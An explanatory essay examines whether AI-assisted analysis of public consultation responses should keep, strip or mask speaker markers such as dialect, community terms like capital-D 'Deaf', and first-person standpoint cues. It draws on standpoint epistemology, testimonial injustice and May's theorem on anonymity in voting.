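# Speaker identity and lived experience as part of what a comment says

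## What a comment conveys besides its position

Governments consult the public before they change a rule, and some companies that build AI systems now ask the public how those systems should behave. Both are forms of value elicitation, which means asking people what they think matters or how a policy or system should work. The answers often arrive as free text, sometimes by the thousand. Aggregation is the work of turning them into one output, such as a summary, a ranking, a set of principles or a count, and language models now do part of it. Consult, a British government tool that sorts consultation responses into themes, has supported 38 live consultations in 10 departments since its pilot began. The government's *Innovation and prototyping* roadmap includes a plan to open it to every central department from 2027, subject to further testing.

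Many comments indicate who is speaking as well as what the speaker thinks. Any feature of a comment that indicates who is speaking is a speaker marker. Dialect is one kind. Another is a community term, a word that a group uses for itself or its experience, often with a sense that outsiders miss. A third is a standpoint cue, a first-person phrase that places the speaker in a group or situation, such as "as a carer" or simply "we". Standpoint cues often introduce lived-experience testimony, which is a report of what happened to the speaker, offered as a reason for a view. People disagree about whether aggregation should keep or remove speaker markers.

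### One comment in three versions

Take an invented consultation. An agency asks how an AI assistant should refer to deaf people, and a participant writes:

> As a Deaf person who signs, y'all keep saying "hearing impaired". We don't.

An editor, or a model with an instruction to tidy the text, might put this into standard English and leave the speaker in place:

> As a Deaf person who signs, I notice that you keep saying "hearing impaired". We do not use that term.

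A summary for a busy official might read:

> Some people dislike the term "hearing impaired".

| What the original contains | Standard English, identity kept | "Some people" version |
|---|---|---|
| Dialect ("y'all") | removed | removed |
| Community term (capital-D "Deaf") | kept | removed |
| Claim to first-hand knowledge ("As a Deaf person who signs") | kept | removed |
| Speaking for a group ("We don't") | kept | removed |

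The middle column matters because people tend to discuss dialect and identity as one thing. Rewriting a comment in standard English need not remove the standpoint cue. A rewrite can also keep the dialect but drop the speaker's identity, as in "Y'all keep saying 'hearing impaired'. Quit it." Both are often lost together because a single instruction, such as "restate this as a clear, neutral point", can lead a model to both correct the grammar and switch to the third person.

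Even the light edit involves some interpretation. In the original, "As a Deaf person who signs" grammatically describes "y'all", meaning the agency, so the editor has to add the missing "I". "Y'all" also addresses several people, while standard "you" could mean a single official.

The last version changes the position as well as the speaker. It replaces a statement about how a community talks ("We don't") with one about a feeling ("dislike"). It also drops the complaint, made by "keep saying", that the agency has done this before. "Some people" could be anyone, including hearing people who prefer plain words.

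The capital letter in "Deaf" is the easiest of these markers to overlook. *Determinants of health-related quality of life*, a study of deaf and hard of hearing adults in Greece, follows James Woodward's convention of writing lowercase "deaf" for the audiological condition of not hearing and capital "Deaf" for people who share a sign language and a culture. Someone who loses their hearing with age is deaf but usually not Deaf. Speech has no capital letters, so anyone who transcribes a spoken answer or translates a signed one has to decide which form to write.

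### What stands behind "We don't"

An outsider may not know the history behind the participant's few words. "Hearing impaired" was once the polite term because, as the National Association of the Deaf's *Community and Culture* guide explains, people thought it rude to call somebody deaf outright. Most in the community now reject the term because it treats hearing as the standard and anything else as damage. The World Federation of the Deaf and the International Federation of the Hard of Hearing agreed that nobody should use it, and Merriam-Webster's *hearing-impaired* entry dates the World Federation's recommendation of "deaf" and "hard of hearing" to 1991.

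Individual deaf people give more practical reasons. *Is it still ok to call someone hearing impaired* (England, 2020) includes several. One woman avoids "hearing impaired" because "some people can expect more than I can give" when they hear it. Another says that people take "deaf" more seriously and make more effort. These comments describe how listeners respond to each term, and people who have used both are best placed to observe that. An official who reads only that "some people dislike the term" would not learn that such reasons exist.

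The invented participant's "we" is credible for Deaf people who sign but doubtful for everyone with hearing loss. The National Association of the Deaf states that deaf and hard of hearing people "overwhelmingly" prefer those two labels. Yet some of the people in England's article preferred "I have a hearing loss", and a columnist for AARP, the American organisation for older people, writes that she often says "I have a hearing impairment". The Government of Canada's *Writing about people with hearing loss* guide advises everyone to avoid "hearing impaired" but calls it particularly offensive to Deaf people, with a capital D. The words "who signs" help an official make this distinction. The agency could then write a two-part rule in which the assistant says "Deaf" of signing communities and follows the usage of a person who describes herself as hearing impaired. With the "some people" version,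 the agency could only ban the term or give no guidance.

### Where markers drop out of a pipeline

A typical model-assisted process has six stages between a participant's comment and an official's decision: collect, clean or translate, extract claims, cluster, summarise, and weigh. Actual systems merge or reorder them. In *Position*, Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) describe a workflow for online deliberation that puts rounds of reflection and exchange between collection and synthesis. On such a platform, markers can reach other participants as well as officials.

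Whether a model receives a participant's identity along with the comment can depend on where the form records it. *ThemeFinder*, the open-source package behind Consult, takes two columns as input: a response ID and the text of the response. If a participant ticked "Deaf" in a separate box and then wrote only "we don't say that", the model would receive the comment with no indication of who "we" refers to. It would receive her identity if she stated it in the comment itself.

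Some public bodies deliberately remove information during cleaning, usually for privacy. Under TfL's *AI Public Disclosure Statement*, Transport for London removes names and contact details before any AI analysis, and a built-in cleaning process then removes anything else that could identify the respondent. Talk London, the Greater London Authority's engagement site, makes the same commitment in its own *AI public disclosure statement*. Whether "As a Deaf person who signs" counts as identifying depends on the cleaning rule. The phrase reveals little about who the respondent is in a consultation of all London, but it might identify a single passenger in one about a small station. At the government department that runs Consult, the team formats the data but does not change the free text, according to the official record, DSIT's *Consult* (2025). Translation also belongs at this stage, and a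 translator may unintentionally remove every marker in the comment.

The next step is extracting claims. Talk to the City's *tttc-turbo documentation* describes how the application breaks interviews, surveys and forum posts into "atomic" claims and files them under topics. An atomic claim is short and stands on its own, which leaves little room for "as a Deaf person who signs". A claim can also stay linked to its speaker and still misrepresent their view. *Finding cruxes in T3C*, an account of a prototype extension to the same tool, describes one such error. From an essay by Katja Grace, the model extracted the claim that working on AI capabilities is crucial for learning to do alignment research, which came from a list of other people's opinions that she was addressing. The invented comment could cause a similar error, since the participant quotes "hearing impaired" in order to reject it.

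Clustering puts similar claims together. In Consult, a model first labels each response as agreeing or disagreeing with the proposal. It then generates topics from batches of responses, merges those that overlap, and rewords any that take a side, to produce a "neutral topic framework". DSIT gives "freedom of choice" and "descriptive food labelling" as examples of topics from a consultation on food advertising. The invented comment might be grouped under "terminology for deafness", beside comments from people who are happy with the current term. Its text remains on file, and a final step maps every response to its topics, but an official who looks only at the chart won't see that a Deaf signer wrote it. Members of the public quoted in Nesta's *AI Social Readiness Advisory Label Report* were mostly positive about Consult, though many doubted that it could cope with regional slang, sarcasm or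 emotional language. DSIT reports that the generated themes are robust to grammar and spelling errors, but this answers only part of that worry, because regional words such as "y'all" are not errors.

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested the summary stage by collecting 3,000 written opinions from Americans, 300 on each of ten questions, and comparing 18 language models' summaries of them. The summaries systematically under-represented minority viewpoints. A purpose-built judging model scored the summaries, and its ratings correlated with those of human annotators at about 0.48, well above the correlation for general-purpose models but far from perfect. The finding also concerns rare opinions, which are not necessarily the opinions of small groups. The point in the invented comment would be both if few Deaf signers reply and nobody else raises it.

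Officials at the last stage weigh what has reached them. If an earlier stage deleted the markers of who was speaking, and nobody kept the originals accessible, officials can no longer tell who said what.

### Stripping and masking

That last condition distinguishes masking from stripping. Stripping means deleting or rewriting speaker markers before a reader or model receives the comment. Masking means hiding them from the person or model that scores the comment while keeping them on record for later use. Examination boards mask candidates' names by putting numbers on scripts instead, so the marker cannot tell whose script it is but the office can find out afterwards.

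The response ID in *ThemeFinder* makes masking possible in the same way, since an analyst can use it to link a scored response back to details in another file. Certain checks depend on this link. For example, one question in the UK government's published evaluation of the Department for Transport's own Consultation Analysis Tool was whether the tool is systematically less accurate for people with certain protected characteristics. To compare accuracy across groups, evaluators need some record of which responses came from which group.

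Masking works cleanly on tick-boxes and fairly well on an opening phrase, which a program can cut out and store under the ID. It works badly on markers that a sentence needs grammatically, such as the "we" in "We don't", because hiding them means writing a different sentence.

### Evidential weight and political weight

A marker can affect a comment's evidential weight, its political weight, or both. Evidential weight is how much the comment should change a reader's belief about the facts or about what is at stake. Political weight is how much the comment should count in a decision because of who has a right to be heard. The two are hard to tell apart in the invented comment because "As a Deaf person who signs" affects both.

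Suppose a hearing interpreter who lives abroad writes to the agency. She has noticed that receptionists who see "hearing impaired" on a booking form raise their voices, while those who see "Deaf" phone for an interpreter. If she is a careful observer, the agency has learned something about the problems "hearing impaired" causes. But the assistant will never describe her, and she is not a citizen of the country making the decision, so her comment carries almost no political weight despite its value as evidence.

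Suppose the agency already has a sound survey of Deaf signers and has read four hundred comments that give the same reason. The next Deaf signer who writes in with that reason won't change anyone's beliefs. But she is still one of the people the decision would mainly affect, and she has as good a claim to be heard as the first person who wrote. Consultation practice recognises this sort of claim for respondents in general. DSIT lists "the need for all responses to be appropriately read and considered" among the open legal questions about Consult, and that need still applies when a response contains nothing new.

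### The dispute

The case for removing markers rests on equality. Enríquez and colleagues point out that town halls favour people with time, confidence and rhetorical skill, and shut out shift workers and non-native speakers. They think online discussion has an advantage because it can focus on ideas instead of the speakers' social identities, which reduces the influence of status hierarchies. Rephrasing and translation let somebody with little formal education present an argument on equal terms with a barrister. A marker, by contrast, invites a credibility discount, in which the reader believes a speaker less than the evidence warrants because of who the speaker seems to be. The invented participant could face that discount for writing "y'all", which has nothing to do with deafness. She could also face it from a machine, since some language models rate writers of certain dialects more harshly.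 Markers can also bring unearned influence. Anyone can type "as a Deaf person", or write "we" without having asked the others. If such phrases bring extra attention, a Deaf participant who prefers to keep her deafness private is at a disadvantage.

Enríquez and colleagues approve of platforms that verify who participants are and let them speak under pseudonyms. They treat the loss of minority views in summaries as an unsolved problem, and they do not ask for comments to be stripped of details about the speaker.

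Defenders of markers argue that "We don't" is testimony about how a group talks, and that the reason to believe it is that a member of the group wrote it. Without the speaker, it is a bare assertion that readers will judge by what they already think, which on this subject is often wrong. When *Exploring Collaboration to Center the Deaf Community in Sign Language AI* tested machine-learning practitioners on Deaf awareness, 31% answered every terminology question correctly. A notable error among the rest, though not necessarily one they all made, was to regard "hearing impaired" as appropriate. Of those who got an answer wrong, nearly half had experience in sign language processing. Standpoint theory, a family of philosophical views about how social position shapes what people can know, generalizes the defenders' point. Defenders also argue on political grounds that officials cannot give an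 affected group its hearing if they cannot tell which comments came from it. They attribute the credibility discount to a fault in the reader or the model, and argue that stripping markers leaves the fault in place while destroying the record an auditor would need to find it.

Masking identity markers is a compromise for some purposes, but someone has to decide when to restore them. People who fear the credibility discount will want them restored only after scoring, for audits. That will be too late for anyone who regards "We don't" as testimony, because a scorer can't judge how much weight the words deserve without knowing who is speaking.

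## Arguments that who is speaking is evidence

How far to believe a report depends partly on how the speaker learned of it. Suppose two people write to a transport authority that a station's lift breaks down every week. One uses a wheelchair and changes trains there each morning, and the other read about it on a neighbourhood forum. Even if they use the same words, the second report has passed through at least one more person, who could have exaggerated or confused two stations. If the authority asks how long the last repair took, only the first writer is likely to know. American federal courts similarly require witnesses, in general, to have personal knowledge of what they describe, and exclude second-hand statements unless one of many exceptions applies.

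The difference between first-hand and repeated reports grows with the number of comments. Ten passengers who each found the lift broken have made ten observations, while ten people who repeat the same forum post have passed on only one. If an editor reduces every comment to "the lift is unreliable", a count will treat the two sets as equal.

In a short comment, a standpoint cue such as "as a wheelchair user" may be the only indication of how the speaker knows what they claim. The cue is imperfect because it doesn't establish that the speaker uses the station being discussed, whereas "I was stuck there on Tuesday" does so without mentioning any identity. The value of ordinary testimony depends on the speaker's contact with the facts, and group membership is a clue to that contact.

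### What stories add to a rule

Researchers at Cornell Law School saw many examples of such contact while running Regulation Room, a website where the public could discuss rules proposed by the US Department of Transportation and other agencies. In some of these rulemakings, up to 95% of commenters had never taken part in one before. According to *The Value of Words* (Epstein, Heidt and Farina, 2014), the project first tried to teach newcomers to argue as professionals do, with explicit reasons and support for factual claims, but the newcomers kept telling stories. The researchers eventually concluded that many of the stories contained "situated knowledge", which people gain from living with the conditions a rule would change. They sorted the stories into four types.

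Narratives of complexity show disagreement within a group that officials had treated as having one interest. The department wanted airlines to make check-in kiosks accessible, and organisations representing travellers with visual disabilities strongly agreed. But one commenter began, "As a visually impaired person I DO NOT believe kiosks access would be beneficial." The commenter couldn't read airport signs and relied on a ticket agent to call someone to help them through security to the gate. More kiosks would probably mean fewer agents and a longer wait for that help. In a discussion of electronic recorders for truckers' driving and resting time, a commenter questioned the agency's estimate of paperwork savings. He filled in his own paper log books, which cost him $12 a year, so the estimate didn't fit a business like his.

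Narratives of contributory context identify causes that may lie outside the agency's power but affect whether its rule will work. When the department was considering whether to require aircraft to return to the gate during long tarmac delays, a self-described commercial pilot explained why crews might resist. The pilot wrote that most airlines pay crews for the scheduled flight time or the actual time away from the gate, whichever is longer. A crew that waits two and a half hours and then flies for two is paid for four and a half hours. If it returns to the gate after the wait and the flight is canceled, it may be paid for only two.

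Narratives of unintended consequences describe effects the agency did not want. One trucker who was testing an electronic recorder wrote from an exit ramp in Montana, 16 miles from home, where he had to wait ten hours before he could legally drive on.

Reframing narratives change what the issue is about. Many drivers objected to the recorders because the department had previously required them only for flagrant violators. These drivers felt that a universal rule treated law-abiding people as offenders, regardless of what the devices cost.

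These comments depend on speaker markers to different degrees. Without its opening phrase, the kiosk comment might at first seem like a general dislike of machines, and officials could miss that the rule's intended beneficiaries disagreed about it. An editor who wanted to hide the writer's disability would also have to delete the inability to read signs, which is the core of the argument. The trucker on the exit ramp doesn't need to say "as a trucker", because his story shows that he is one. The pilot's marker is useful mainly as a lead. Once officials have looked at the airlines' pay agreements, they know about the incentive regardless of who mentioned it.

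Epstein and colleagues chose these comments to illustrate their categories. They don't report how often each type occurred or whether any story changed a rule, and they acknowledge that officials would have to judge whether a story is true and how typical it is. They suggest that some stories should prompt an agency to collect ordinary data, and that others identify values a cost-benefit analysis should consider. Flanigan (2022), in *Credibility and the Standpoint Expectation*, draws on the philosopher Rachel Fraser to warn that a story can also lead readers to accept several claims together. The trucker's story combines the claim that he had to wait on the ramp with the claim that the recorder, not the legal limit on driving hours, was to blame. He argued that without the recorder he could legally have unhooked his trailer and driven home.

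### Disbelief and missing words

A reader can disbelieve good testimony. In her 2007 book *Epistemic Injustice*, the philosopher Miranda Fricker uses the term "testimonial injustice" for cases where a hearer gives a speaker less credibility because of prejudice about the speaker's group. This wrongs the speaker and keeps the hearer from learning something from the speaker.

Flint, Michigan, is a plausible instance. In April 2014 the city began taking its drinking water from the Flint River. Residents, most of them Black and many of them poor, soon complained of rashes and of the water's colour and smell. Officials repeatedly told them that the water was safe. In 2015 outside researchers found high levels of lead in tap water, and a local paediatrician found that more children had raised levels of lead in their blood. The officials were wrong, but their motives are harder to establish. They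 had money and reputations to protect, and disbelief out of self-interest isn't quite what Fricker describes. Nobody can see or taste lead in water, so the complaints were evidence only that the water had changed after the switch, but that was reason enough to test it thoroughly.

Fricker's remedy is for hearers to recognise the likely effect of prejudice and raise their estimate of the speaker to compensate. They have to know who is speaking to do this, so masking would rule it out. Flanigan, who opposes most uses of identity as a credential, accepts that someone who tends to overlook low-status speakers may have reason to give them more credit. She distinguishes this correction from the claim that such speakers are generally more reliable than others.

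Listeners can also misunderstand a speaker without being prejudiced, because neither they nor she has words for what happened to her. Fricker calls this hermeneutical injustice, in which a gap in a society's shared concepts unfairly makes it harder for some people to make sense of their own experience. Sexual harassment is the standard example. Flanigan notes that people recognised it as a distinct wrong only once women joined discussions of working conditions. Before that, a woman could describe a remark or a touch, and her employer might see it only as flirting.

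Community terms can fill such gaps. *Experiential Expertise in Law* describes López's work with Terrell Carter and Kempis Songster, who were both serving life without parole. They and other prisoners replaced the official name of the sentence with "death by incarceration" because they thought "life" misdescribed it. The term now unites a national coalition, and four United Nations human rights bodies have used it. A summariser who changes it back to "life without parole" names the same sentence but drops the claim that it is a kind of death sentence, while one who adopts the term as their own takes a side. Quoting the term with attribution avoids both problems, provided that the summariser still knows whose term it is.

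### Noticing and understanding

Fricker's two injustices concern how a society receives and interprets people's experience, whereas standpoint theory concerns what a speaker's position lets her know. Standpoint theory began with Marx's argument that workers are better placed than owners to see how owners exploit them. Nancy Hartsock adapted the argument to women in 1983, starting from the division of labour between the sexes. In 1986 Patricia Hill Collins described Black women as "outsiders within", who see institutions from the inside without fully belonging to them.

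The weaker claim is that social position affects what a person is likely to notice. Someone who crosses a city on a mobility scooter learns which entrances have steps. The philosopher Quill Kukla argues that people of colour are more likely than white people to see racism because more of it happens around them. In *Standpoint Epistemology and Epistemic Peerhood*, Toole (2023) makes the claim precise with an example in which two friends divide a restaurant bill in their heads and get different answers, $43 and $45. If both saw the bill and are equally good at sums, each should take the other's answer seriously. If one guessed without looking at the bill, the other has more evidence. If one has drunk too much wine, the other reasons better with the evidence they share. Toole defines an epistemic advantage as having better evidence or reasoning better with it, and argues that marginalised people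 tend to have such an advantage on questions about their own marginalisation. An advantage can also be narrow, since having read the bill doesn't help anyone decide whether the restaurant charges too much.

The stronger claim is that a subordinate position can be the basis of a better understanding of society, including parts that powerful people misunderstand. Hartsock wrote of "a particular and privileged vantage point on male supremacy". Toole reserves the word "standpoint" for this deeper understanding and, like the philosopher Alison Wylie, holds that people have to achieve it.

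Theorists insist that a standpoint must be achieved because it is hard to believe that subordination produces insight automatically. If it did, no subordinated person would accept the ideology that justifies her position, yet some do, as Tilton (2024) points out in *That's Above My Paygrade*. Women's experiences also vary with race, class and disability, so being a woman doesn't supply a single view of society. On the usual account, people achieve a standpoint through consciousness-raising, in which they meet, compare experiences, name what those experiences have in common and ask what produces it. Toole compares the process to professional training. One of her examples is the concept of colourism, which helps people notice that light-skinned Black actresses appear on magazine covers more often than darker-skinned ones. López's co-authors had spent decades reading and reflecting with other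 prisoners on their shared situation.

Toole concludes that belonging to a marginalised group is neither necessary nor sufficient for having its standpoint. She also concedes that it is hard to tell who has achieved one, which is a serious problem for anyone reading comments. A reader who sees "As a Deaf person who signs" learns the speaker's social position, but not whether she has spent years comparing experiences with other signers or has never discussed the subject. The phrase can therefore support the weaker claim, but a reader who takes it as proof of superior insight goes further than most standpoint theorists.

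### What outsiders can know

Even the weaker claim leaves open where the advantage comes from. Lidal Dror, a philosopher whom Toole cites, accepts that oppressed people tend to know more about how their own oppression works. He attributes this to their greater relevant experience and stronger reasons to understand it. He doesn't think this knowledge is closed to others in principle, except for some matters that depend on what the experience feels like. He also warns that oppressed people can absorb the ideology that harms them or have motives not to look closely. Toole accepts all this but replies that oppressed people still tend to know more.

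A tendency is enough to make a standpoint cue evidence. But Dror's account changes the cue's role, because if experience and motivation are what matter, the speaker's identity adds less to a comment that already shows both. According to *Zetetic standpoint epistemology*, a post on a Cardiff University blog, social location could still stand in for such factors when a listener can't observe them. Listeners can't observe them in most short comments.

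Tilton argues against a conclusion that many people draw from standpoint theory, that members of dominant groups face serious and inescapable limits on what they can know about other people's oppression. It follows from the premises that only members of a marginalised group can achieve its standpoint and that people without the standpoint cannot know certain important things. Tilton rejects the first premise. Her main example concerns two white feminists of the 1970s. Susan Brownmiller's 1975 book on rape drew on the racist myth that Black men are especially likely to commit it. Gerda Lerner had criticised that myth in 1972 and connected it to the mistreatment of Black women. Brownmiller's race helps explain her mistake, but Lerner was also white and avoided it. Tilton adds that the idea of inescapable limits gives dominant groups an excuse, since nobody can blame them for failing to learn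 what they cannot learn.

Some knowledge seems to require first-hand experience. Kukla argues that disabled people learn things about buildings by moving through them in a particular body, and that a description alone won't convey this knowledge. Tilton accepts such examples but thinks they show the value of experience in general, since a mechanic has the same sort of advantage with cars. Public consultation already assumes that Tilton is right about much of what matters, because many of the officials who read comments are outsiders, and asking an affected group for testimony would have little point if outsiders couldn't learn from it. Outsiders can also contribute evidence, as the hearing interpreter in the invented consultation did.

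### Deferring to whoever is in the room

The philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò accepts the basic theory, calling its central claims "entirely unobjectionable" in an abstract for a 2020 talk at CEPPA, a research centre at the University of St Andrews. He objects to how people put it into practice, which is often by deferring to whichever member of a marginalised group happens to be present. His *Being-in-the-Room Privilege* begins with a journalist called Helen, who offered him a story because she had "no idea what it's like to be Black". Táíwò is Black and a philosophy professor, but neither fact established that he knew more about that story than Helen did.

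Táíwò argues that the people whom an injustice hits hardest are the least likely to be in the room. The abstract of a later talk, Cooper Union's *Being in the Room Privilege* (2022), mentions people in prison, people without enough work and the 44 percent of the world's population without internet access. Online consultations also leave people out. Comments that begin "As a Deaf person" come from Deaf people who have an internet connection, some spare time and enough confidence in written English. Deaf people without these may have quite different experiences. Jacobin's *Oppression Is Not a Prep School* (2022) summarises his further argument that deference caricatures marginalised people and weakens relationships between people with common aims. The title is his phrase for the idea that suffering an injustice doesn't by itself teach anyone what to do about it.

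López replies that the expertise she means forms in the groups with the least power, whose members share a situation and develop an account of it together. On her view the expertise belongs to the group, and a member counts as an expert to the extent that the others recognise their shared experience in what that person says. A single online comment will seldom contain enough information to apply this test. A submission from an organisation that explains how it consulted its members may contain more. But a group's endorsement doesn't guarantee that its account is complete. The organisations that backed accessible kiosks may have spoken for most of their members, but their support alone would not have alerted the department to the problem one traveller described.

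Some philosophers defend deference outright. *Standpoint Epistemology and the Epistemology of Deference*, by Tilton and Toole, discusses an example from Pearlman and Williams in which a non-binary person says that whimsical signs on all-gender toilets, such as mermaids or aliens, are harmful. Pearlman and Williams argue that a listener who isn't non-binary has a presumptive duty to accept this, even if the speaker gives no reasons, because the speaker has relevant experience that the listener lacks.

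Tilton and Toole object that a listener who defers stops inquiring. She may reach the right conclusion about the mermaids, but she can't defend it to a sceptic and is unlikely to recognise similar harm elsewhere. Habitual deference also leaves marginalised people to do all the work of getting things right. Tilton and Toole think standpoint theory calls for inclusion, not deference. A listener should give a marginalised person's testimony special weight when the speaker's marginalisation is relevant to the topic, and should treat a surprising claim as a reason to ask why the speaker believes it. The same applies to marginalised people who challenge progressive views, and Tilton and Toole advise caution before judging that such people have false consciousness.

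Tilton and Toole's advice suits a conversation better than a consultation. An official who finds a comment surprising usually can't question the person who wrote it, and so has to rely on the comment itself to learn why they hold that view. That is a reason to keep what the speaker thinks together with the experience behind it. Tilton and Toole also don't specify how much extra weight is appropriate, and officials would need at least a rough answer to apply the idea consistently to thousands of responses.

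### The cost of expecting disclosure

Flanigan criticizes the standpoint expectation, a social norm under which speakers reveal their identity or history when they argue and listeners use it to judge their credibility. She grants that people can learn from the experiences of the oppressed, but objects that the norm encourages people to use a credential outside the subject it covers. A retail worker has an advantage in explaining what it is like to live on the minimum wage. If she writes, "I'm a retail worker. Here's why raising the minimum wage will not cause unemployment," she is making a claim that her experience doesn't cover. Even when she describes living on the minimum wage, readers may wrongly assume that she speaks for retail workers in general.

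The norm also gives speakers a reason to exaggerate. Flanigan gives the example of the rapper the Notorious B.I.G., who described a childhood without heating or Christmas presents. His mother later told a reporter that her son had never missed out on Christmas. The norm may do the most harm to people who would rather say nothing about themselves. A survivor of sexual violence might have to disclose the attack before others treat her as credible on the subject, and a trans person might have to come out to speak about trans healthcare. Flanigan calls this a double bind because such speakers must give up either their credibility or control over their own story. She recommends options for anonymous participation and blind review.

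She supports her case more with plausible mechanisms than with measurements of how often listeners make mistakes. She cites research suggesting that people reason worse when identity is prominent, but acknowledges that some of it is controversial. Measurements could also help settle whether affected people judge some questions better than other people do.

A defender of markers can accept most of her argument, because it counts against requiring people to identify themselves, and an agency can keep what people volunteer without requiring it. Removing markers also takes some control away from speakers, since a participant who chose to write "As a Deaf person who signs" presumably wanted the reader to see it. However, a voluntary practice can become an expectation once people notice that standpoint cues attract attention. An agency can limit this by giving weight to a cue only where it bears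 on the claim being made.

### Which markers bear on which claims

A comment often contains several claims, and a marker that supports one may be irrelevant to another. The invented Deaf participant claims that the agency keeps writing "hearing impaired". The agency can check its own documents, so it doesn't matter who noticed. She also claims that signers don't use the term. "As a Deaf person who signs" supports that claim because it suggests she has regular contact with other signers. Her "we" extends the claim to people she has never met, so hearing from a few more signers or running a survey would add a good deal of evidence. The capital D suggests that she knows the community's conventions, although a hearing person could learn it from a style guide. "Y'all" is irrelevant to both claims, though it might matter if the agency wanted to know how people talk in a particular region.

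| Claim | Speaker | What the speaker's position adds |
|---|---|---|
| The agency keeps writing "hearing impaired" | Deaf signer | Nothing, because the agency can check |
| "We" don't use that term | Deaf signer | Likely contact with the usage in question |
| Paper log books cost $12 a year | Trucker who does his own paperwork | An indication of which businesses the figure fits |
| Crews may lose pay if the aircraft returns to the gate | Commercial pilot | A lead, until officials have read the pay agreements |
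| A higher minimum wage won't cause unemployment | Retail worker | Little, because the job doesn't reveal the effect on the whole economy |

Saying "as an X" adds most when a claim depends on experience the reader lacks. It can also help when the reader wouldn't have expected the view from an X. The kiosk comment met both conditions, since its author opposed a measure intended to help people like the author.

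The phrase adds no evidence when a comment argues from premises anyone can check, or when its details already establish what the label would suggest, as in the trucker's account of the exit ramp. It may still matter to who is entitled to be heard. The category can also be too broad. A hospital learns almost nothing about whether its cots are safe from "as a parent", but it can investigate a report that "my son climbed out of one in March".

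## Arguments that who is speaking matters politically

Turning a voter away because surveys have already predicted her vote would wrong her, even if officials would learn nothing new from her ballot. A Deaf signer whose comment repeats what four hundred others have written has a similar claim to have it accepted.

A commenter's claim to be heard leaves open whether the agency should know who she is. In one tradition of democratic theory, a fair procedure ignores who holds which view. Other theorists argue that people should have more say in decisions that affect them more, or that some people can't get a fair hearing unless they can speak as themselves.

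### The anonymity condition

Social choice theory studies how groups turn individual votes or judgements into collective decisions. Suppose n people choose between two options. Write 1 for a vote for the first option, −1 for a vote for the second and 0 for an abstention, so that v₁ is the first person's vote, v₂ the second person's, and so on up to vₙ. An aggregation rule f takes this list and returns 1, −1, or 0 for a tie. The rule satisfies anonymity if

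f(v₁, v₂, …, vₙ) = f(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ)

whenever the second list contains the same votes as the first in a different order. If two people swap votes, the result must stay the same. It can therefore depend only on how many people voted each way.

Anonymity is one of four conditions in a theorem that Kenneth May published in 1952. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains that majority rule is the only voting rule that satisfies all four. The rule must also give a result for every possible list of votes, and it must be neutral, so the result reverses if everybody reverses their vote. Finally, it must respond positively, meaning that a person who moves towards an option never harms it and always breaks a tie in its favour.

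*A set of independent necessary and sufficient conditions for simple majority decision* (Hansen 2009) sets out the short proof step by step. Suppose each option has the same number of votes and the first one wins. If everybody reverses their vote, neutrality requires the second to win. But each option still has the same number of votes, so anonymity requires the first to win again. This is a contradiction, so equal numbers must produce a tie. If one person then moves towards the first option, positive responsiveness makes it the winner, and further moves in the same direction can't undo the win. The same reasoning applies to the second option, so the option with more votes always wins.

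Under anonymity, the outcome of a vote cannot change just because different people cast the same votes. For example, suppose five people vote on which term an AI assistant should use. Two Deaf signers choose "Deaf" and three hearing people choose "hearing impaired", which wins 3–2. If signers' votes count double, "Deaf" wins 4–3. But if one signer and one hearing person then swap votes, "hearing impaired" wins 4–3, even though two people still support "Deaf" and three still oppose it.

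May's anonymity condition limits what a rule may do with votes, but it doesn't require anybody to hide names. A polling clerk checks each voter against a register because equal counting requires that nobody vote twice. Hiding names doesn't guarantee that the condition is met either, since an agency that read unsigned comments and gave long ones double weight would violate it.

May wrote that a more usual label for his anonymity condition was "equality". Bartholdi, Hann-Caruthers and colleagues (2021) argue in *Equitable Voting Rules* that anonymity and equality differ. In their example, nine voters live in three counties of three. Each county elects a representative by majority, and the representatives then choose a policy by majority. Voters 1 to 5 support policy A and voters 6 to 9 support B, so A carries the first two counties and wins. If voters 5 and 9 swap views, B carries the second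 and third counties and wins, although A still has five supporters. The rule violates anonymity but privileges no voter, since each is one of three in one of three interchangeable counties.

Bartholdi and colleagues count a rule as equitable if every voter has the same role in this sense. Some equitable rules give a united minority considerable power. Under one such rule, a proposal passes if a university department and a university-wide committee both support it unanimously, and a majority decides all other cases. Since every academic belongs to one department and one committee, they all have the same role. A consultation could protect groups in a similar way without favouring particular people, but only if the groups were interchangeable. Giving Deaf signers double votes fails even this looser test, so anyone defending it has to argue that unequal roles can be fair.

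### Equal voice and protection from reprisal

Giving some people more political say than others has an unattractive history. In 1861 John Stuart Mill proposed extra votes for educated people because he thought they judged public questions better. Officials who gave some comments extra political weight because of who wrote them would have to explain why their scheme was fairer than Mill's.

Equal voice is harder to achieve with comments than with ballots, though, because one person can send a single line while a trade association sends a hundred pages. The legal scholar Nina Mendelson's *Rulemaking, Democracy, and Torrents of E-Mail* (2011) cites a study of 1990s rules from two American regulators, in which businesses filed 77% of the comments. Deleting "as a manufacturer" from those comments would hide the imbalance without reducing it.

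Protecting commenters from reprisal is a stronger reason to conceal their identities. American agencies commonly post comments online, where a nurse's employer could read what she thinks of its staffing levels. Mendelson suggests that an agency could refuse anonymous comments but remove a commenter's name from the posted version on request. The agency would still know who wrote the comment. Mendelson would also let agencies give anonymous comments less weight, particularly when the commenter claims to draw on personal experience.

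Her proposal works when the danger comes from other readers. It does little for an undocumented migrant who wants to comment on an immigration rule, because he fears the agency itself. Removing names also won't protect a nurse who writes "as the only Deaf nurse on my ward". She may have to choose between a comment that identifies her and a vaguer one, and she can judge the risk better than an editor can.

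### Who is affected?

The best-known argument starts from the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. Fung and Gray, in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace the idea to a maxim in Roman law, "What touches all similarly must be approved by all". Many credit its modern use to the political scientist Robert Dahl, who thought it was probably the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find. But he saw that it had awkward consequences, since a friend in Latin America had joked that his people should vote in American elections because the results mattered so much to them.

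The philosopher Robert Goodin accepts that consequence. In an influential 2007 article, he argued that nobody can identify the affected people in advance, because who is affected depends on the decision, which depends partly on who takes part. He concluded that the principle has to include everyone whom any possible decision might affect. For many decisions, this would give everyone in the world a vote through representatives. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts that this is the only coherent version of the principle but argues that it can't settle where one electorate ends and another begins, which is what people wanted it to do.

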